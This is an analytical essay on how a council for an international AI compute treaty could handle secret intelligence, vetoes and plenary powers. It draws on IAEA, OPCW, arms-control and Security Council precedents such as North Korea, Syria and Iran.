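The Board met in closed session later that month because the evidence included confidential safeguards material. Staff showed the members the laboratory results and then the pictures. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from an American government laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that the Board had until then only held discussions and heard statements. It had never sat quietly through a presentation of evidence about one country. On 25 February the Board, without a vote, called on North Korea to give access to the sites.

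North Korea refused the inspection, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. Its statement called the pictures "intelligence information" fabricated by the United States, and said that accepting the inspection would legitimise American spying. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, with China and Libya voting against, and referred the case to the Security Council. The IAEA's formal account for all member states, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), contains much less than the Board had seen.

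| Audience | What the IAEA gave it |
|---|---|
| The Board, in closed session | Detailed laboratory findings and the satellite pictures |
| The Security Council, at an informal briefing | Blix's description of the findings and the pictures |
| All member states | The resolutions, letters exchanged with North Korea, and a summary that cites only "subsequent information" for the hidden storey |

The closed session let the United States share its pictures with the whole Board, including China, without publishing them. The pictures gave the agency two exact places to ask about, and no member insisted on a vote against the request. Without the pictures, the inspectors would have known that waste was missing but not where to look.

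But the finding of 1 April did not depend on anyone believing the pictures. The Board ruled that North Korea was refusing access that its agreement required, not that it had hidden waste, and every member state could confirm the refusal from the letters. The secret evidence only had to be good enough to justify asking for a visit. When North Korea objected that the agency was using a third party's information, the inspectors could also answer that their own samples had raised the doubts first.

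Neither secrecy nor the referral got anyone into the two sites. The Security Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. A later IAEA report records that inspections stopped altogether from September 1993, so the agency lost track of declared installations as well. In May 1994 North Korea was unloading fuel rods that held a record of the reactor's past operation. Blix warned that it would be too late within days to set some aside for measurement, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). North Korea kept unloading them, and inspectors never established how much plutonium it had separated.

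For AI, some of the evidence would no longer need to be secret, because anyone can now buy satellite pictures of a data centre. But pictures cannot show what the chips are computing. That information would probably come from an informant or an intercepted message, and those sources are easier to lose than a satellite if the evidence is disclosed.

### Why governments keep quiet about violations

Fear of exposing a source is one likely reason why no state is known to have demanded a chemical inspection. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that the same fear often keeps governments quiet about violations they have discovered. Once the violator and others learn how a government found out, they can change how they communicate, move a site or arrest an informant. After the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the CIA concluded that publicity about its photographs had harmed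 its ability to collect intelligence. Its analysts wrote in a memo that the Soviets would know exactly which mistakes to avoid.

The usual view is that international organisations help states cooperate by spreading information. In their book, Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, compare that role to a conveyor belt and argue that sensitive information needs a bank vault instead. An organisation with good protection can analyse the intelligence and act on it without releasing it widely. If *B* is what a government gains from a finding, *A* is what it loses if others adapt, and *ℓ* is the chance of a leak, a simple version of the condition for sharing is

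$$B > \ell A$$

Suppose the harm from losing the source would be five times the value of the finding. The government will then share the finding only if the chance of a leak is below 20%. At the leak rate assumed earlier, 2% per member, that chance is 4% for a council of two and 26% for a council of fifteen, so the government would share only with the smaller council.

The calculation leaves out who the members are. On a council of the United States and China, each country's most likely suspect is the only other member. An American report about a secret Chinese cluster would go to the government it accuses, and a vault would not prevent that. The November draft's rule that both powers receive everything, read literally, would cover even a tip from a third country. This is a serious weakness in Scher and colleagues' design, because they rely partly on intelligence agencies to find hidden chips.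 Under the September council, a government could at least brief the inspectorate before the accused state heard about it, provided the staff could withhold the material.

To test their argument, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science teaching site, they found that states shared more intelligence as the IAEA became better able to protect it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The book adds interviews, archival research and cases from war crimes trials, trade disputes and foreign investment. In one case, the United States helped set up and pay for the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia but withheld evidence linking senior leaders to atrocities.

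The finding on sharing is more convincing than the one on facilities. The IAEA started relying on information from others after the 1991 Gulf War, when it also gained better sampling methods and the Cold War had just ended. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of secret facilities. Researchers can also count only the disclosures that somebody later revealed, so their count would be lowest for an organisation that kept its secrets perfectly.

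Governments may withhold intelligence even from an organisation that protects it well. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that it believed to be a nuclear reactor. The IAEA had years of experience with intelligence by then, but the United States did not brief it on the evidence until April 2008. Under either AI draft, a government with good intelligence would also have to choose between telling the inspectors and attacking the site.

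Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that secrecy gives power to whoever holds the information. In 1978 the United States found that Pakistan had misled it about the Pakistani nuclear weapons programme, and kept this secret. Suppose a government reports 80% of the violations it sees by rivals and 10% of those by friends. If both groups cheat equally often, the council will hear about eight violations by rivals for every one by a friend. The overall record would be unfair even if each finding were correct. On AI, the United States and China would probably supply most of the intelligence to a council of any size.

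Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that exposing violations can itself weaken an agreement, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. If an AI council announced that three laboratories had broken the training cap, some governments might conclude that keeping to it was foolish. But a council could use the same argument to hide its own failures, and outsiders would have no way to tell whether it was protecting the agreement or itself.

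### Two governments in a closed room

Washington and Moscow handled their arms control disputes in small private commissions. The one for SALT, their arms limitation agreements of the 1970s, was the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in Geneva at least twice a year. Its rules kept the proceedings private unless both sides agreed to release them.

The commission dealt well with ambiguous behaviour. In 1973 the United States asked about new Soviet silos that might have been for extra missiles. The Soviet side said they were for launch control, and American officials accepted this after watching the construction. In 1975 the United States asked whether the Soviet Union was testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, and the suspicious activity soon stopped. The Soviet side complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, and the United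 States changed the shelters. Neither government had to admit a violation in public, which made it easier to stop the disputed activity.

At the time, outsiders learned very little of this. The Carter administration released a summary of the exchanges in 1978, when it wanted the Senate's support for a second treaty. By then critics in Washington suspected the commission of hiding violations, and Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, later made the same complaint. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a similar problem is likely with AI, where domestic opponents could use any remaining uncertainty to demand still more assurance.

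The critics had a better case over the radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. American satellites spotted it in 1983, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow it. Soviet delegates insisted in the commission that it was for tracking objects in space, and the Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989. Private talks had worked when a government was willing to change course quietly, but they gave a government no reason to abandon a project it wanted to finish.

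The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission had even less success with a Russian cruise missile that the United States declared illegal in 2014. Washington at first gave few details, to protect its sources, and did not publicly name the missile until 2017. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling anything. NATO formally backed the accusation in December 2018, after the United States had shared more intelligence with its allies. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile and claimed that its range was legal. The public could only choose between the two governments' claims, and the treaty ended that August.

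New START's commission was the most routine of the three. The State Department usually announced when and where it had met and said that the delegations had discussed practical issues. The department also published each side's totals of warheads and launchers, so outsiders could follow the results without access to the discussions. Wasil and colleagues note that diplomats and the earlier commission had settled the disputes under START I, New START's predecessor. But as of January 2023, New START's commission had not met since October 2021, and the treaty expired in 2026 without a replacement.

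These commissions are a reasonable model for a US-China channel on AI, but a poor one for deciding cases against other countries. In a US-China channel, each power would have its own evidence and would not need to trust a joint verdict. Few governments had a direct stake in the shape of a silo cover, but an AI council might tell a company in Brazil to stop a training run, and Brazil would want to know why. The commissions were also far too slow to interrupt a training run.

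### False evidence and an accused state that cannot answer it

Intelligence can be wrong, and a government can plant it. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Agency staff checked the names and details against public records, and in March the agency told the Security Council that the letters were forgeries. A council of diplomats who saw the letters for an hour in a closed meeting might well have believed them.

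Another doubtful document became public in November 2012, when the Associated Press published a leaked graph that appeared to show Iranian calculations for a nuclear explosion. Physicists soon noticed that its figures were wrong by a factor of nearly a million, a mistake that either a forger or an Iranian scientist could have made. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a research organisation in Washington, warned that the IAEA's credibility would suffer badly if it did not vet such material rigorously. Its analyst Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considered intelligence sharing risky for both inspectors and spies, but still critical to effective verification.

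Secrecy makes errors harder to correct because the accused state, which knows the facts best, may not see the evidence. In 2008 the IAEA reported that it could not give Iran some of the documents on suspected weapons research, because the agency had seen them but had not received copies. An innocent government in that position can only deny everything, as a guilty one would.

States outside the council may come to see inspectors as working for whichever country supplies the intelligence. North Korea's accusation that inspectors were spying was self-serving, but the CIA's later use of UNSCOM to spy on Iraq made such accusations harder to dismiss. Under an AI agreement, suspicion would be strongest if the United States accused a country whose companies compete with American ones. If the evidence stayed secret, that country could not tell whether the accusation was about security or commerce.

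If a government votes to shut down another country's data centre on evidence it cannot describe, its own parliament and voters also cannot judge whether it voted well. The Security Council faced this problem with its sanctions on suspected supporters of al-Qaeda, which froze people's assets based on intelligence they could not see. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's measures against one of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, partly because he had no chance to answer the evidence.

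### What publicity does to a debate

Opening the meetings would make members easier to hold to account, but it might also make the discussion worse. The US Federal Reserve provides unusually good evidence. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and members believed that staff erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts, and soon decided to publish new ones too, after a five-year delay.

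Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used this change to test whether people who care about their reputations argue less when others will read what they said. They built a dataset of the opinions members voiced and found that publication made members less willing to disagree about both current interest rates and the likely direction of future policy. Greenspan had predicted something similar when he warned Congress that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

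Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, also found a benefit. They used software to sort the transcripts by topic. After 1993, meetings became more scripted and less interactive, and members cited more numbers. Because the economy was changing too, they compared newer members, who had reputations to build, with experienced colleagues under the same conditions. The newer members brought more figures and a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy. In the policy discussion, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

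The newer members also gained influence over what their colleagues, especially Greenspan, talked about. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from better preparation mattered at least as much as the loss from conformity. Neither study shows whether the committee set better interest rates. Some of the disagreement missing from the transcripts may have moved into private conversations before the meeting.

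The Fed's experience probably applies best to a panel of technical experts, because members of the Fed's committee speak for themselves. An ambassador on an AI council would speak for a government, so dissent would depend less on personal courage. For ambassadors, the main danger of an open meeting is that their governments would find it embarrassing to change position in front of an audience. The SALT commission suggests that this danger is real, since both sides altered their conduct there without having to explain themselves.

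### Making secret decisions easier to check

The easiest improvement is to publish the finding, the votes and the reasons while keeping the evidence secret. The IAEA Board did part of this in February 1993, when it adopted a resolution in closed session and released the text to all members. An AI council could also state how confident it was and whether it had relied on inspectors' measurements, intelligence supplied by members, or both. Readers would still have to guess how often the council was wrong, but after ten or twenty findings, events would have confirmed or refuted some of them.

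If votes are published, a small state that depends on American chips may not dare to vote for an inspection in the United States. A secret ballot would protect it, and would make votes harder to buy because the buyer could not check how a member voted. But it would also hide which governments were protecting a violator. One compromise would be to vote secretly on whether to inspect, since an inspection punishes nobody, and openly on whether a party has broken the agreement. A council of two cannot use a secret ballot, because each member always knows how the other voted.

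Another remedy is to admit observers from parties without seats. The treaty could provide for three, drawn by lot for each case from a list of people with security clearance. They would read the evidence, attend the meeting and then say publicly whether the published summary was accurate. If each reader has a 2% chance of leaking, adding three to a council of fifteen would raise the chance of a leak from 26% to just over 30%. The government supplying the intelligence would want to reject some observers, and each rejection would make the remaining ones less convincing to outsiders. Observers could expose a council that misdescribed its evidence, but they could not tell a real intercept from a good forgery, so they would not protect against a member that had fooled the council.

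Independent technical review is better suited to catching forgeries. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of true findings and mistakenly confirm 10% of false ones, and that their errors are independent of the council's. If they confirm a finding, the government that put the chance of a violation at 46% should raise it to about 89%. Even a government that ignored the council should raise its estimate from 30% to about 79%. This works only if the reviewers see the original material and do not come from the accuser's allies.

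The Security Council eventually accepted something similar for its al-Qaeda list. In 2009 it created an ombudsperson, who hears from the people on the list and asks governments for the information behind each case. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the whole sanctions committee rejects it or a member refers the case to the Council. Governments can still withhold their intelligence, but they have some reason to share it, because withholding it weakens their case with the ombudsperson.

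An AI treaty could also allow secret intelligence to justify an inspection but require any compliance finding to rest on what the inspectors measured or on a refusal to let them in. This is roughly what happened with North Korea, and it means that outsiders don't have to trust the intelligence. But if a developer deleted everything before the inspectors arrived, the council might have to clear a party that most of its members believed guilty.

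Delayed release would help historians and voters more than an accused party, which might have lost its chips years before. In its 1993 *Report by the Director General on the Implementation of the Agreement*, the IAEA promised its full membership a summary of the Board's latest discussion within a short time. An AI council could likewise give the full membership prompt summaries, then release full minutes after five years. It would have to withhold anything that identified an informant, who might still work at the same laboratory. Five years may also be too short for frank discussion, since the Fed's members started to speak differently even though nobody would read their words for five years.

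## What happens when the council is blocked, and what can the full membership do?

Suppose American satellites photograph a large building in western China with its own power plant and rows of new cooling units, and China has declared no chips there. Under the November draft, the United States can request a challenge inspection, but the two-member council must approve it by consensus, so China can block it. Taking away China's vote would leave the United States to decide alone. There is also no conference to appeal to. China would face the same problem if it suspected a site in Nevada. This is the hardest case for a council of two, and the one that an agreement between the United States and China most needs to handle.

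### What the accuser can still do alone

The veto matters less at a declared site. Monitoring is continuous and an American inspector has to approve each supervised run, so the United States doesn't need a vote to get in. It has less control over a run that has already started, because China can veto an order to pause it. China can also veto any new sensor the technical body wants to install.

No inspectors are on site at a hidden cluster, so the United States has to rely on satellites and other remote monitoring. Article X forbids China to interfere with these or to conceal violations from them. Informants may be more useful. Scher and colleagues would void any contract that stops employees from reporting violations, and would have parties offer asylum to informants and their families. A government that punished an informant would break the agreement, but only the council could find that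 it had done so, and China could block that finding too.

China's refusal would also be evidence, but its strength depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30% chance that the building holds a prohibited run, and that a guilty government would refuse 95% of the time. If an innocent government would refuse half the time, to protect military secrets, the refusal raises the estimate to only about 45%. If an innocent government would refuse 10% of the time, the estimate rises to about 80%. The accuser therefore learns less from a veto, which the treaty allows, than from a refusal that breaks a rule, like North Korea's in 1993.

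Deadlock favours the accuser on sales of chip-making equipment, because Article VI requires the council's consensus for any sale, even between parties. The United States could therefore keep new machines out of Chinese factories by withholding its agreement, and China could do the same to American factories. Blocking sales would hurt the accused country within a few years, but it would not affect chips already in place.

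Article XII contains the strongest measures. It lets a party with credible evidence take "protective actions" without asking the council first. These range from sabotaging software to bombing a data centre. Except in an emergency, the party should start with trade sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

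With two members, that review would be useless, because the attacker would block a finding against itself and the country under attack would block a finding that the attack was justified. The attack is supposed to end once the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has stopped, but the attacker could probably veto that certification too.

The promise not to retaliate is even harder to believe. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. An American president thinking of bombing a Chinese data centre would have to assume that China might retaliate in kind, so the threat is less credible than against a weaker state.

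Withdrawal would hurt the accuser more than the accused. If the United States withdrew because China had cheated, it would have to give up its own larger clusters during the twelve months' notice, while China could complete about 125 training runs at the draft's cap on a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips. Under general treaty law, a serious breach by one party can entitle another to suspend its own obligations, which is quicker than withdrawing. The United States did this with the INF Treaty in February 2019, six months before its withdrawal took effect. But suspension would free both countries to train whatever they liked, which is what the accuser wanted to prevent.

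Scher and colleagues mention some stronger measures without adopting them. The two governments could install kill switches in each other's declared clusters, or require every new chip to carry a lock that several parties must keep approving. The locks would eventually affect hidden clusters too, as older chips wore out and were replaced. Either measure would let the accusing government act without a vote or a bombing, but it would also let each government cripple the other's AI industry over a false accusation.

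These powers work fairly well at declared sites but badly at hidden ones, where the accuser can watch and threaten but cannot find out what is in the building. A red-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless both governments vote to stop it, would probably help more than any of them. Each government could then inspect the other whenever it chose, within the draft's annual limit. It is uncertain whether either would sign it.

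### How the OPCW's members took over the Syrian case

A veto ended an international investigation in Syria, and the full membership of a different body later revived it. The UN Security Council had set up a joint team with the OPCW in 2015 to establish who was responsible for chemical attacks there. The team blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015. On 24 October 2017, Russia vetoed a one-year renewal of the team's mandate (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*). Two days later, the team reported that Syria had also used sarin at Khan Shaykhun that April.

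The United States tried again to extend the mandate on 16 November. Russia vetoed that draft too, and a rival draft from Bolivia failed the same day, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*. Japan then proposed a 30-day extension, during which the Secretary-General would collect ideas for changing how the team worked. The proposal won 12 of 15 votes, according to the United Nations, but Russia cast a third veto and the mandate expired at midnight on 17 November.

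| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Renew the joint team for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Renew the joint team for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it by 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 | Vetoed |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW conference | Let the secretariat identify attackers | 82 | 24 | 26 | Adopted |
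| 9 July 2020 | OPCW council | Give Syria 90 days to comply | 29 | 3 | 9 | Adopted |
| 21 April 2021 | OPCW conference | Suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | Adopted |

Russia has no veto in the OPCW. On 29 May 2018 the United Kingdom and 11 other countries requested a special session of the conference. Such a session needs the support of a third of the members. More than 64 had agreed by early June, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. At the session, delegates voted down five amendments to the British proposal, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They then adopted the proposal.

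The decision directed the secretariat to identify the attackers in any Syrian case where OPCW fact-finders had concluded that chemical weapons use was at least likely and the joint team had not reported. This restored most of what the Security Council had lost, and no veto could dismiss the staff doing the work. The members also had to pay for it, and that November the conference approved the funds. In *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, Sanders-Zakre (2018) considered the approval a notable gain for the convention.

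The new team's first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had used sarin or chlorine in three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. In July the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had made and stored them. The decision passed with 29 votes, one more than the required two-thirds of all 41 members. The director-general reported in October that Syria had met none of the demands. In 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold office (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021). *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) notes that the organisation had never before suspended a member's rights.

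The suspension passed because the convention counts only yes and no votes, not abstentions. DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* reports that the proposal needed two-thirds and that 87 of the 136 states that took part voted in favour. Those 87 were 85% of the yes and no votes, but if abstentions had counted, the proposal would have needed 91. A rule requiring a majority of all 193 OPCW members would have defeated both this decision and the one in 2018.

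The conference created the new power less than a month after states asked for a special session, but the other steps were slow. Seven months had already passed since the joint team closed, the new team's first report took another 21 months, and the suspension came four years after the attacks at Ltamenah. An AI treaty could save much of this time by giving the secretariat the power to investigate from the start. Even then, no conference could act fast enough to stop a training run that lasted weeks.

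The conference also depended on its council. The convention lets the conference suspend a party that has failed to do what the council requested, on the council's recommendation. If two more council members had abstained in July 2020, the request would have failed, and the conference would have had to rely on its vaguer power to "redress and remedy" violations. A full conference that may act only on its council's recommendation can do little when the council is blocked.

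The suspension did not make Bashar al-Assad's government comply. The OPCW cannot expel a member, as the news site Syria Direct pointed out at the time, and Russia and China could veto stronger measures in the Security Council. Syria regained its rights only on 9 July 2026, 19 months after rebels overthrew Assad, when the OPCW council restored them by consensus (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*).

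Under the 2021 decision, only the conference could restore the rights, and only after Syria had completed every measure. In November 2025 the conference handed the matter to the council in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). It told the council to take account of "any progress made" and said that this set no precedent. The council then acted while Syria was still taking its first steps towards destroying leftover weapons. That was sensible because the new government was cooperating, but under a strict reading of the 2021 text it would have had to wait.

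### Findings against Iran, and what came after them

No member of the IAEA's Board has a veto, so the Board has been able to rule against Iran even when great powers disagreed. On 24 September 2005 it found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with Venezuela against and 12 members abstaining, including Russia and China. Inspectors had reported most of the undeclared work behind this finding by late 2003, but the Board had waited while France, Germany and the United Kingdom negotiated. On 4 February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to have the case reported to the Security Council, and Russia and China voted in favour.

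The Board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, because Iran had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. Nineteen members voted for the resolution, three voted against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso), eleven abstained and two did not vote.

The Board needs only a majority of the yes and no votes for such decisions. The OPCW council requires two-thirds of all its members, which on the Board would be 24 votes. Under that rule, the 2006 referral would have passed, but the findings of 2005 and 2025 would have failed. The September AI draft also uses a majority, so its council could probably make findings even if the great powers disagreed about them.

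The 2006 referral left the response to the Security Council, which told Iran to stop enriching uranium. That December, 15 months after the Board's first finding, the Council unanimously imposed sanctions, and it added three more rounds by 2010. Iran meanwhile went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 before it accepted limits in the 2015 nuclear deal. The sanctions probably helped bring about that deal, but it took nine years.

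In 2025, the finding was followed within a day by an Israeli attack rather than Security Council action. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in nine days later. Israel had prepared its attack long before the vote, so the finding did not cause it, but Iran accused the agency of supplying a pretext and suspended cooperation. Inspectors left the country in early July. The agency could then no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

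If an AI council found a violation, other bodies might do nothing until the model was in use, or a government might treat the finding as permission to attack. The November draft makes an attack more likely than the IAEA's statute does, because the draft allows its council to recommend protective actions in response to a violation. If the accused state expelled the inspectors, the council would also lose them when the other parties most needed to know what was happening.

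### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes to stop them

Besides its 24-day process for access to suspect sites, the 2015 deal with Iran came with a rule designed to get around vetoes. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted the earlier UN sanctions but let any state taking part in the deal bring them back, in a procedure that diplomats call "snapback":

1. The state notifies the Security Council that Iran has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
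2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it does not adopt one, the old sanctions apply again.

A permanent member can normally use its veto to block sanctions. Under this procedure, it could veto only the resolution that would have kept sanctions from returning. Once a state had sent a notification, the United States, France or the United Kingdom could each ensure that the sanctions returned, and Russia and China could not prevent it even together.

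France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent a notification on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so was due to expire. On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted won four votes, from Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria, with nine against and two abstentions. It needed nine in favour, so it failed without a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned 30 days after the notification.

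Iran, Russia and China do not accept that this happened. They argue that the notification had no legal effect because the Europeans had broken the deal themselves, partly by keeping sanctions past 2023, when they had promised to lift them, and had skipped steps in its dispute procedure. The Europeans answer that they had started that procedure in January 2020, and that Iran held more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. In October 2025 the three objecting governments told the UN that all of Resolution 2231 had expired.

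Russia and China's refusal matters because the restored sanctions ban major weapons sales to Iran, and the two countries are among the most likely sellers. UN sanctions committees also work by consensus, so either government can obstruct the committee that is supposed to monitor these sanctions.

An earlier dispute had the opposite outcome. The United States left the deal in 2018 but sent its own notification in August 2020, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected. When the United States announced that September that the sanctions were back, almost no other government applied them. In both years, governments disagreed over who was entitled to start the 30 days, because nobody could win the dispute by a vote once the period had begun.

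An AI treaty could use the same rule for chip exports. If a party filed a complaint, shipments to the accused state would stop after a few days unless the council voted to let them continue. This might work better than it did against Iran, because so few countries make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States all stopped shipping, other governments' objections to the complaint would matter much less, unless the accused state was one of those suppliers.

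Snapback's thirty-day wait would be far too long if the aim were to interrupt a training run. But any single party could file a complaint, and a shorter deadline would make false ones more damaging. The treaty could require the director-general to confirm first that the anomaly was real and still unexplained. It should also let the council restore shipments in part, unlike snapback, which brought back every old sanction at once.

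Reversing the burden also does not keep inspectors in the country. On 9 September 2025, during the 30 days, Iran agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on how inspections could resume. It abandoned that agreement after the sanctions returned. The threat of sanctions had given Iran a reason to bargain, and that reason disappeared once the Europeans carried out the threat.

### Which decisions suit the full membership

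A plenary body would do best with decisions that can wait for a meeting, apply to every party and do not require secret evidence.

| Task | Suitable for the plenary body? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting the budget | Yes | Every party pays, and the decision comes once a year |
| Electing council members | Yes | Parties without a seat can replace members who ignore them |
| Giving the secretariat new powers | Yes | The OPCW conference did this within a month of the request |
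| Changing general rules | Yes | All parties have to obey them |
| Lowering the training cap in an emergency | No, except to confirm it later | A new method could spread before the delegates met |
| Suspending a party's rights | Yes | A council of rivals should not remove a member's vote alone |
| Hearing appeals | Yes, with a deadline | States outside the council can judge its conduct |
| Approving an inspection | No | The run could end before enough governments replied |
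| Examining raw evidence | No | Too many governments would hold the secrets |
| Ordering a run to stop | No | Staff can pause it in hours |

Control of the budget gives the members considerable power over an inspectorate. In 2018 the OPCW's new investigators would have had a mandate but no money if the conference had refused to fund them. A majority that disliked an inspectorate could withhold its funding without amending the treaty. Both AI drafts would need a rule for years when no budget is adopted, perhaps that the previous year's budget continues. Without such a rule, either the United States or China could stop the technical body's work under the November draft by refusing to agree on its budget.

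If a party appeals an order to halt a run, the order has to stay in force during the appeal, or the run will finish before the hearing. But the wait can be expensive for a party that turns out to be innocent. If the appeal lasted as long as the new Syrian government's wait for its vote, leaving 10,000 chips idle would cost about $277 million at the earlier price of two dollars per chip per hour. The conference could elect a small appeals panel each year and require it to rule within a month. Parties would then get a review by people the council had not chosen, without the full membership having to meet.

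Suspension should also take away something the violator values. Syria still had its chemicals after it lost its vote. Both AI drafts let only parties run large clusters, so a conference could suspend a violator's right to buy new chips or start supervised training runs, along with its right to vote. That would hurt most states badly, but it would have less effect on a country that designs and makes its own chips.

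The conference in the September draft could not act as the OPCW's did in 2018, because it can consider a compliance case only if the council reports it, which takes eight votes. The draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies allows special sessions "as required" but does not specify who may call them. The full membership could get around a deadlock if a third of the parties could call a special session and the conference could take up any case that the council had left undecided for a fixed time.

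The November draft has no plenary body to do any of this, and its review conferences cannot change the agreement. If the United States and China blocked each other, the other parties could only complain, impose their own sanctions or leave.

### Can a bloc capture the full membership?

Governments that lose votes in a full conference often call it politicised. After the 2018 decision on Syria, Kalamanov expressed Russia's "categorical disagreement" and warned of a divided organisation (*Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, 2018). Syria's ambassador, Al-Sabbagh, argued that the decision had no basis in the convention (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh*, 2018). The Russian Embassy in Nepal said the conference had no right to assess the work of a team that the OPCW had not set up or controlled (*Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions*, 2018).

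The legal complaint has some merit. The convention requires the conference to review compliance and take the measures needed to ensure it, which can reasonably include finding out who broke the rules. But it does not mention investigators who name attackers, and the 2018 decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), acknowledges that the Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace. An AI treaty could avoid this argument by listing the conference's emergency powers.

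Later evidence gives less support to the complaint about bias. The OPCW's investigators later blamed Islamic State for one attack, so their findings were not all against the Syrian government, the target of the British proposal. Assad's government had declared 26 chemical weapons sites, and the OPCW suspected about 100 more. The government that replaced Assad's has since amended the declaration, which supports the 2021 finding that Syria had not declared everything but does not prove who carried out each attack.

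Still, outvoting a large minority caused problems. The OPCW had usually decided by consensus, and Russia later complained at the United Nations that Western states had broken with that practice in suspending Syria. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Russia, China and Iran were among the 15 states that voted against the suspension. The convention's members also failed to agree on a final document at their review conference in November 2018. An AI conference split in this way might be unable to agree on ordinary matters, such as how to count a new type of chip.

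The IAEA's General Conference provides a clearer example of a majority misusing its power. In September 1982, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials by two votes. The United States walked out and suspended its participation and payments until the following year. Because it paid about a quarter of the regular budget, a narrow majority's decision to punish Israel put inspections in every country at risk.

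A two-thirds rule would have prevented that decision while still allowing both of the OPCW's decisions. The treaty could also require a factual report from the secretariat before any suspension, so that a majority could not punish a state merely for being unpopular. Credentials need their own rule, because a conference could otherwise avoid the safeguards on suspension by excluding a delegation on a technicality.

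States could still buy votes. A country that makes AI chips could offer cheap ones to dozens of small states, each with as many votes as China. Most of these states would have little direct stake in an inspection elsewhere. Vote buying would be most dangerous on questions decided by a simple majority, such as elections and perhaps the budget. A higher threshold makes a decision more expensive to buy, but it also reduces the number of votes needed to block one. If all 193 members voted, a state could defeat a suspension with 65 votes under a two-thirds rule, compared with 97 under a simple majority rule.
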